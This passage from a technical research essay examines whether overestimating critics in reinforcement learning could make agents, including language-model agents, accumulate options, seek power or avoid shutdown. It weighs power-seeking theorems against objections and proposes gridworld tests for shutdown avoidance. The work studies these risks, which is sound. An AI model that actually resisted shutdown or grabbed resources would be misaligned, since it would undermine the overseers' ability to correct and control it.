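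The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also show that the action leading to more POWER is sometimes less likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, an action leading to a state with a POWER of 0.75 is optimal for a third of randomly drawn reward functions, while the alternative, which leads to a state with a POWER of 0.67, is optimal for two thirds.

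### Training that can be redirected

Turner and Tadepalli removed the requirement that policies be optimal. Suppose a training process sometimes produces agents that favour outcomes in set A over those in set B. The process is retargetable from A to B if some fixed swap of its settings, such as the rewards for two outcomes, turns every case that favours A into one that favours B. If n different swaps do this and never produce the same settings twice, at least n times as many permutations of the settings favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. Even an agent that picks one of the three endings at random meets the condition, because it is always more likely to pick a fruit than death.

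Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player starts with five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose every action except down kills the player. If each action has its own reward and the agent takes the action with the highest reward, at least four times as many permutations of the rewards favour another action as favour down. If the rewards depend on later outcomes instead, most reward functions favour down, because it leads to many more outcomes.

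The result also depends on how well the system explores. DQN explores this game too poorly to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards can redirect it elsewhere. An algorithm able to explore three more rooms could fetch a sword as well as a key. If it stayed in the first room because the key earned more reward, swapping the two rewards would make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be easier to redirect, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

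An agent with an overestimating critic could also meet this condition. If trained agents kept their options open under most reward functions, that would fit the theorem but would not show whether critic error contributed.

### Objections and replies

Results about permuted rewards may be weak evidence about the system that developers train. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values would produce a robber, but that does not mean this person could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more permutations that favour crime without making a crime much more likely.

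Thorstad (2024) raises a related objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, arguing that the theorems assume almost nothing about the system's designers. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

This objection does not apply to maximization bias, which arises under the reward function the developers actually chose, so the argument from critic error does not depend on assumptions about how the goal might have been different.

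Thorstad also objects to both arguments that a tendency to keep options open is much weaker than a willingness to disempower humanity. He notes that most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it. Similarly, a critic that overvalues a state by 0.4 will lead an agent to give up as much as 0.4 in reward to get there, but not to accept a penalty of 10 unless the bias has accumulated over many steps to a comparable size.

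Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave, where it might do something like count sheep. By the theorem about optimal actions, most permutations of the rewards would favour entering Dreamland, so designers could make agents safe by offering it. If we reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all much alike, we give up the method of counting states, which the conclusion about shutdown also depends on.

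An agent with an overestimating critic could be drawn to Dreamland because its states are near-equal options, whose value maximization bias can inflate. An accurate critic would assign no added value to the extra states. This is evidence against premise 4, because the error attracts the agent to varied states that give it no influence over anything outside Dreamland.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the claim that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney defines an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one situation allows every lottery that another allows and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power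 can predict such choices without further information about the agent's goals.

The proof uses a choice between two options. With ten outcomes, an agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. The table gives the expected utility for two kinds of agent.

| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
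|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Obtain one good outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |

We can't say which choice gives more power without knowing the goal. We can predict more confidently when an agent could gain almost complete control over the outcome, because that would help with almost any goal.

Power in this sense need not come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings another suggests, so each has complete power over the order. Even if a critic overvalued exactly the states with the most power, that alone would not show that the error leads the agent to take power from other people.

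Turner also has a reservation about what these theorems imply for trained systems. He and Tadepalli cite his 2022 argument that reward changes a network during training but does not ensure that the trained system tries to obtain reward. If so, a theorem about what most reward functions favour may not describe the system's goals. Critic error could still have an effect because it influences the training updates. An actor that learns from an overestimating critic can acquire a habit of collecting options whether or not it pursues reward.

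### Telling useful options from overvalued ones

The power-seeking theorems do not involve estimation error, so an accurate critic may also assign higher values to states that keep options open, for example when those options have real value. Maximization bias would be an additional cause, and the two can act together. If a set of tools increases the return by 0.1 and the critic overestimates that benefit by 0.3, the agent will give up as much as 0.4 of return to get the tools. The error can therefore be measured by subtracting the real benefit from the most return the agent will give up.

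Suppose a robot can use a default tool or give up 0.3 in reward to collect a set of eight. In a workshop with varied jobs, each job is equally likely to need any of the eight tools. The robot sees the job before it chooses a tool, and it earns 1 if the tool fits and 0 otherwise. The critic's value estimates are accurate in this workshop. In a workshop with identical jobs, every tool earns 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. There, the critic estimates the value of each tool in the set from five samples, but its value for the default tool is exact.

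| | Varied jobs, accurate critic | Identical jobs, overestimating critic |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's value of the free tool | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| Critic's value of buying the set | 0.70 | 1.34 |
| Average return from buying the set | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Return if seven of the tools are then removed | −0.175 | 0.70 |
| Critic's value of buying, with 100 times the data | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The robot prefers to buy the set in both workshops, but this is the right choice only in the workshop with varied jobs. With identical jobs, the set earns a disappointing 0.76, less than the 1.00 the free tool earns, so the preference disappears with more data.

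Unused options are weaker evidence of overestimation than they seem. In the workshop with varied jobs, the robot leaves seven tools unused during each job, but it may need them for other jobs. A better test is to remove tools after training and see whether the return falls. This test needs many episodes if some options, such as a fire extinguisher, are valuable only in rare emergencies.

More data can strengthen a preference based on correct values. A robot that does not yet know which tool fits which job gets little benefit from owning eight tools, but it benefits more as it learns. A preference based on error should fade, provided the system gets new data on all the options and its learning rate falls enough for the noise to average out.

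In the workshop with identical jobs, a double estimate with independent errors would value the set at 0.70, and the robot would stop buying it. However, Double Q-learning strongly undervalued states with many arms in an earlier experiment, so if a preference disappears under Double Q-learning, researchers should check the estimates against actual returns before concluding that overestimation caused the preference.

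### An experiment with rooms and doors

A limited search of the literature found no study that links critic error to resource gathering or shutdown avoidance in trained agents. The large studies that measured overestimation in Atari games and simulated robots averaged it over the states the agent visited and did not compare states by POWER. A small gridworld would be enough to start testing for a link.

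An agent starts at an equal distance from two chambers. Each chamber has either two or eight rooms and either eight or 32 doors, divided evenly among its rooms. Entering a room gives a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then the episode ends. Every room has the same expected reward, so a critic without errors would assign every chamber the same value.

Researchers would first train the critic on fixed records of either 64 or 6,400 visits to each chamber, divided evenly among its doors. This keeps the agent's choices from affecting how well it samples each chamber. The table gives the predicted bias after 64 visits, before discounting. POWER treats each room as a place where the agent stays.

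| Rooms | Doors | POWER | Bias if doors to a room share one estimate | Bias if each door has its own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 1.46 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.46 |

If the critic uses a single estimate for all the doors to a room, the bias increases with the number of rooms, and therefore with POWER. If it keeps a separate average for each door, the bias depends only on the number of doors and is unrelated to POWER. Premise 4 could therefore be true for one critic and false for another in the same environment. A neural network probably falls between these cases, depending on whether it identifies doors that lead to the same room.

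Every bias in the table is a tenth as large with 6,400 visits, so a chamber with more POWER can have a smaller bias if the agent visits it more often. With shared estimates, a chamber with eight rooms and 6,400 visits has a bias of 0.05, while one with two rooms and 64 visits has a bias of 0.10. If error drives the agent's choices, the agent should tend to prefer the two-room chamber, which has less POWER.

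For comparison, a second version of the task would show the agent every room's reward before it chooses a door. A chamber with eight rooms would then really be worth 1.42 on average and one with two rooms 0.56, so an accurate critic should favour the chamber with eight rooms, however many doors it has. Researchers could calculate the exact values for both versions and also train a double estimate on two separate halves of the records. They could then let the agent gather new experience and count how many visits pass before any mistaken preference disappears.

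Adding a coin to the example would test whether the agent gathers resources. Suppose taking the coin reduces the agent's reward by 0.2 and opens six more rooms in a chamber that has two. The rewards are hidden again, so the coin is worth nothing. With 64 visits to each version of the chamber, a critic with shared estimates would overvalue the larger version by 0.40 more than the smaller one, so the agent would usually take the coin. With 6,400 visits to each, the difference would be 0.04, and the agent would usually not take it.

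A test of shutdown avoidance needs two versions. In the first, a switch ends the episode, and the software assigns the terminal state a value of zero. In the second, the switch leaves the agent in an ordinary state where nothing more happens, and the critic has to learn that state's value. If the agent avoids the switch only in the first version, the assigned zero is the likely cause. If it avoids the switch in both versions, and does so more when more rooms remain open, that would be evidence that overvalued options cause it to resist shutdown.

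## Whether language models and agents are trained with critics of this kind

Researchers have so far measured overestimates mostly in Atari games and simulated robots, while the most capable current systems are language models. Developers first train these models to predict text and then improve them with reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The reward usually comes only at the end. For a mathematical problem, a program might give 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

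Premise 5 holds for a language model only if its training takes the highest of several noisy value estimates. Whether it does depends on the training method, and developers of the leading commercial models publish little about their methods. Most public evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

### PPO's critic and the advantage formula

PPO trains the language model as the actor and a second network as the critic. The critic estimates Vπ, the average return if the current model continues writing from a given point. Because the critic's target is an average over the model's own continuations, it contains no maximum over actions.

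The actor learns from the advantage, an estimate of how much better a token was than the model's average choice at that point. PPO usually calculates it with a formula that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analysed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Each δ is a temporal-difference error. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher λ gives more weight to the rewards received and less to the critic's estimates.

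Suppose the critic overestimates the next state by e and all its other estimates are correct. The error raises δₜ by γe. It also lowers δₜ₊₁ by e, and δₜ₊₁ has a weight of γλ. The advantage therefore rises by

γe − γλe = γ(1 − λ)e

With e = 0.1, λ = 0.95 and γ = 1, this is only 0.005. With λ = 1 it is zero, because the estimates of all later states cancel and leave

Aₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … − V(sₜ)

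An error in V(sₜ) remains, but it shifts the advantage of every action in that state equally. Schulman and colleagues proved that such a shift does not change the policy update on average, however inaccurate the critic is.

The figure of 0.005 is for a single overvalued state. If the critic overestimates each of the next n states by e, the advantage rises by e(1 − λⁿ) when γ = 1. The table gives this increase for e = 0.1.

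| Overvalued states in a row | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.064 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.063 | 0 |

At λ = 0.95, an overestimate that spans a long stretch of consecutive states affects the actor almost in full. If the critic overestimated a whole region of option-rich states, PPO could still learn to go there. But PPO's critic target contains no maximum, so something else would have to cause the overestimate.

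PPO's actor does favour tokens with high estimated advantages, which is a kind of selection. In DDPG, training moves the actor towards actions that the critic overrates. PPO instead updates the actor by comparing the results of responses that the model has written, and the next round of training uses new responses from the updated model. A token that did well by luck then gets ordinary results, so corrective feedback arrives quickly.

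### Value errors in long reasoning

PPO's critics make large errors on long responses. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Soon after training began, its responses became much shorter and its scores fell, although the reward did not depend on length.

They traced this to the critic's starting point. Developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score complete responses. Such a network gives low scores to unfinished text, so the critic's values rose as each response went on, and every token seemed to be an improvement. For example, if the value wrongly rises by 0.01 per token and λ = 0.95, these rises add about 0.20 to the advantage of a token far from the end, but only 0.045 to that of a token with five rises remaining. The model therefore learned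 to favour tokens that come early, and so to write less.

This error is the reverse of the one in premise 2. The critic undervalued the beginning of a response, where the most continuations are open. The model became too likely to end its response, whereas maximization bias makes an agent less likely to end an episode.

Yuan and colleagues corrected the critic by training it on actual returns before the actor started to learn and using λ = 1 in the critic's targets. The first change alone raised the score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 5.6% to 29.4%, and both together raised it to 41.9%. They also used the method in an internal ByteDance model, so at least one large developer has trained with such a critic.

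Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), at the same company, raised the score further, to 60%, in *VAPO*. They point out that with λ = 0.95, a reward that comes 100 tokens later has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so the actor learns almost entirely from the critic's guesses. They therefore set the actor's λ to 1 − 1/(0.05l) for a response of l tokens, or 0.98 when l is 1,000. Without the critic's preliminary training, the score was 11%. This is strong evidence that critic errors can ruin a language model's training, but the errors did not come from maximization.

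### Flat values and wrong directions

Other errors remain after these repairs. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimated the true value at a point in a response by having the model write many continuations from there and taking the share that succeeded. This estimate often changed sharply within a response, while the critic's estimate hardly changed.

Part of their explanation concerns the critic's training loss. Every position in a response has the same target, the final reward R. If the critic's estimates at the T positions are v₁, …, v_T with average v̄, the mean squared error is

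(1/T) Σ(vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalizes any variation within the response. For a correct response, estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 at two positions have a loss of 0.34, while estimates of 0.5 at both have a loss of 0.25. Averaged over enough responses, the true values still have the lowest loss, so the formula alone does not make the critic wrong. Li and colleagues add that neighbouring positions share nearly all their text and produce nearly the same updates. When they trained the critic on only three well-separated positions per response, its error fell by 11% to 36%, depending on the position in the response.

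Flat estimates tend to be too high where the true value is low and too low where it is high. *Start Classifying* (2026) compared a PPO critic with success rates from 256 continuations and found the first of these errors, with the critic overconfident at points from which the model would probably fail. This overestimate is a source of relative bias, but it has a different cause from maximization bias and does not depend on the number of options. If the true values of two states are 0.2 and 0.9 and the critic estimates 0.5 and 0.6, the relative bias is 0.6 in favour of the worse state, although the estimates still rank the two states correctly.

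Poor sampling may have the same flattening effect. When Li and colleagues trained critics on larger mazes with the same training settings, the estimates became smoother and less accurate. If a network gives unfamiliar states near-average values, it will undervalue a rarely visited state that is unusually good. That counts against premise 2 for critics of this kind.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a PPO critic's estimate moves in the same direction as the true value between points in a response. The directions matched 50.34% of the time at the first check and 45.91% at the last. In one response, the model wrongly claimed to have found the only solution to an equation, and the true value fell by 0.992 while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. Some of the disagreement reflects noise in the estimated true values, but in a test with a fixed actor, agreement was only 51.19%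 even among the clearer changes.

Wang and colleagues' critic adds up changes in the log-odds of success. It agreed with the clearer changes 53.94% of the time, only slightly more often than the standard critic, but replacing the standard critic with it raised average mathematics scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two models. A critic with accuracy near 50% could still consistently overvalue option-rich states, but none of these studies sorted the critic's errors by the number of options.

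Larger critics do not seem to solve the problem. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model, repeating the training ten times at each size. The critics' errors were similar at every size and varied sharply between runs. A critic that wrote out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10 improved more reliably with size.

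### Training without a critic

Many developers avoid these difficulties by having no critic. Shan and colleagues describe a recent move from PPO to methods such as GRPO and RLOO, which have the model write several responses to the same prompt and compare their rewards. The advantage of response i is

GRPO: (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

RLOO: rᵢ − average reward of the other responses

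If one of four responses is correct, RLOO gives it an advantage of 1 and each of the others −0.33, while GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. This calculation doesn't estimate the value of any state, so training can't favor a state because its value was overestimated, and the argument from critic error does not apply.

Selection still affects such training in other ways. If the rewards come from a learned reward model, training favours responses that the model scores too highly. New responses do not correct the error, because the same model scores them. But this selection acts on finished responses, so keeping options open partway through a response earns no extra reward unless the reward model happens to score such responses higher.

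GRPO also gives a large weight to rare successes. When only one of 16 responses succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, compared with 0.26 for each success when 15 of 16 succeed. A wrong answer that the checking program accepts by mistake is reinforced just as strongly. A model that has almost stopped trying an approach learns little more about it, as in the hot stove effect.

Like the company choosing among projects, developers who pick the version of a model with the best measured score should expect it to perform somewhat worse than that score, but this selection does not give the model any preference for options.

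### Off-policy critics for language agents

Episodes in which language agents use tools, operate websites or hold long conversations can be slow and expensive, so some researchers train critics on records of past episodes. This recreates the conditions for maximization bias and extrapolation error. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* names language model fine-tuning as an application where large action spaces matter. The two examples it cites are weak support, because one trains its model with PPO and the other interprets a critic-free method as learning action values.

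Better examples exist, but they mostly avoid a plain maximum. ILQL, which Snell and colleagues proposed in 2022 for learning from recorded text, uses an expectile. The expectile m of a set of values balances the amounts above and below it:

τ × (total excess of the values above m) = (1 − τ) × (total shortfall of the values below m)

The expectile m is the average when τ = 0.5 and approaches the maximum as τ approaches 1. If two equally good actions have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, an expectile with τ = 0.9 is too high by 0.45σ on average, compared with 0.56σ for the maximum. As the number of such actions grows, the expectile's bias rises but levels off at 0.86σ, while the maximum's bias keeps rising. An expectile therefore still overestimates states more when they have more near-equal options.

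ArCHer (Zhou et al., 2024) treats a whole message as one action. Its critic estimates the value of messages the current model would write, so it takes no maximum over actions, and the published code also uses the lower of two critics' estimates. Digi-Q (Bai et al., 2025) uses recorded experience to train agents to operate phones. It samples several actions and trains the model to imitate the one the critic ranks highest, so the actor's training still involves selecting actions by their estimated values. With 16 equally good actions and independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, the chosen action's estimate would be too high by 1.77σ on average.

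*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) replaces numerical values with text. Its critic describes what will probably happen if the current model continues, and learns partly from its own descriptions of the next step. Overly optimistic descriptions could spread to earlier steps, as numerical errors do in bootstrapping, but there are no numbers to take a maximum over.

The method closest to DDPG is the one in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), which updates the actor directly in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Halfway through a comparison of two runs on a number puzzle, the experimenters swapped the runs' critics. Each run ended at the accuracy associated with its new critic, even though it kept its old actor. A critic of this kind largely determines what the model learns, so its errors could matter much more than they do in PPO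 with λ = 1.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) takes a critic already trained with PPO and uses its score for the finished response as the reward for training a model. The critic had learned that long responses are more often wrong, and a model trained on its raw score stopped reasoning. The score could serve as a reward only after the paper corrected it for length. Here again, the critic's error led to less text and fewer open possibilities.

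Depending on their design, some off-policy language critics can reasonably be expected to overestimate option-rich states. A limited search found no study that tests this by comparing such critics' predictions with actual returns at states with few and many options.

### What counts as an option when every step offers the same vocabulary

A language model chooses from the same vocabulary at every step (about 150,000 tokens for the Qwen models used in many of these experiments), so every position has the same number of options if each possible token counts as one.

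A plain maximum over the whole vocabulary would be very unreliable. If all the tokens were equally good and their estimated values had independent normal errors, the maximum would be too high by about 4.5 standard errors. In reality, most tokens would spoil the sentence. A critic that had learned this would rarely rate them highest, but one trained without examples of them might not have learned it.

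The number of near-equal options with separate errors is again what matters. After "the capital of France is", only one continuation is sensible. "So", "thus" and "hence" are three tokens, but they usually lead to the same argument. An agent that can delete a file, back it up or ask its user has three distinct options, even if each takes dozens of tokens to write out.

Researchers could measure this by sampling 64 continuations from a position and grouping those that follow the same plan. They would then count the groups whose success rates differ by less than the critic's typical error. If premise 2 is right, the critic should overestimate the success rate by more at positions with many such groups.

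Rewards of 0 or 1 also limit the error. With γ = 1 and no other rewards, every true value is a probability of success. Wang and colleagues' critic can only give estimates between 0 and 1, so it cannot overestimate a state worth 0.95 by more than 0.05. In a critic with unrestricted outputs, errors can grow without limit.

### Choosing among candidates with a learned score

A language model can also use value estimates after training. The model writes several candidate answers, a second network scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is kept. A process reward model scores each step of an answer, so that a search can drop weak lines of reasoning early. In both cases, the system explicitly chooses the option with the highest of many noisy scores.

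Cobbe and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, tested how the number of candidates affects this choice. Their verifier scored complete solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem, then declined as the number grew to 3,200. They suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

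Ordinary noise would not explain the decline. If true quality and errors were both normally distributed and independent, more candidates would make the winning score increasingly misleading, but the winner's true quality would still rise on average. The decline requires rare candidates with very large errors. For example, suppose 10% of candidates are correct and score 0.9, 0.2% are wrong but score 0.99, and the rest are wrong and score 0.2. With N candidates, the system picks a correct answer if it has at least one correct candidate and none of the misleading ones, which has probability

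0.998ᴺ − 0.898ᴺ

| Candidates | Chance of picking a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 50 | 90% |
| 400 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 14% |

Choosing among finished answers to one question does not favor states with more options. A step-by-step search might, if it values each partial plan by the highest score among its continuations. A plan with eight distinct, equally good next steps would then look better than one with two by 0.86σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scoring errors. The scoring network does not learn during the search, so no feedback corrects the difference.

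An agent that planned real actions this way would meet the first three premises without having been trained to seek options. The effect would weaken if the search averaged over continuations instead of taking the maximum, or if it sampled the same few candidates everywhere and most were near-duplicates. If developers then trained the model to imitate the chosen plans, it could acquire the same preference for option-rich plans, unless they first checked the plans against real outcomes. Cobbe and colleagues found experimentally that choosing among too many candidates does harm, but the preference for option-rich plans remains a conjecture.

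### Training on outcomes after deployment

Developers might also train agents on outcomes after deployment, such as whether a customer renews a contract. Group-relative methods need several attempts from the same starting point, but an agent cannot restart a real negotiation, so developers would have more reason to use a critic and old records. The rewards could also come months late, which would slow the correction of overestimated values.

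Influential positions may be rare in such records. Suppose a purchasing agent has handled 10,000 orders. In 9,980 it chose between the same two routine options, and in the other 20 it had the authority to choose among ten suppliers. Within each group of orders it tried every option equally often, so each routine option has 4,990 results and each supplier has two. If all the options are equally good and each result has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the critic's biases are as follows:

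| | Routine orders | Orders with authority |
|---|---|---|
| Target uses the highest average | 0.008σ | 1.09σ |
| Target averages over past choices | 0 | 0 |

If the critic takes the maximum, it overvalues having authority by 1.08σ more than having routine work. Here the poorly sampled state is both option-rich and influential, as premises 2 and 4 require. If the critic only evaluates past behaviour, as PPO's does, its estimate for the rare orders is unbiased, with a standard error of 0.22σ.

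This example is invented, and real conditions could reverse its result. A neural network might value the unfamiliar position much like routine work, as the flattened critics suggest. If the rewards from influence come after the records end and the developers count missing rewards as zero, the critic will undervalue that influence. If one supplier is clearly the best, most of the maximization bias disappears.

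Developers could look for the bias without giving the agent more authority. They would use half of the 20 records to pick the best supplier and the other half to estimate its value (a double estimate), then compare that estimate with the supplier's result in the first half. One comparison is too noisy to prove anything, but the average gap over many kinds of rare position would show whether choosing the highest estimate had made authority look more valuable than it is.
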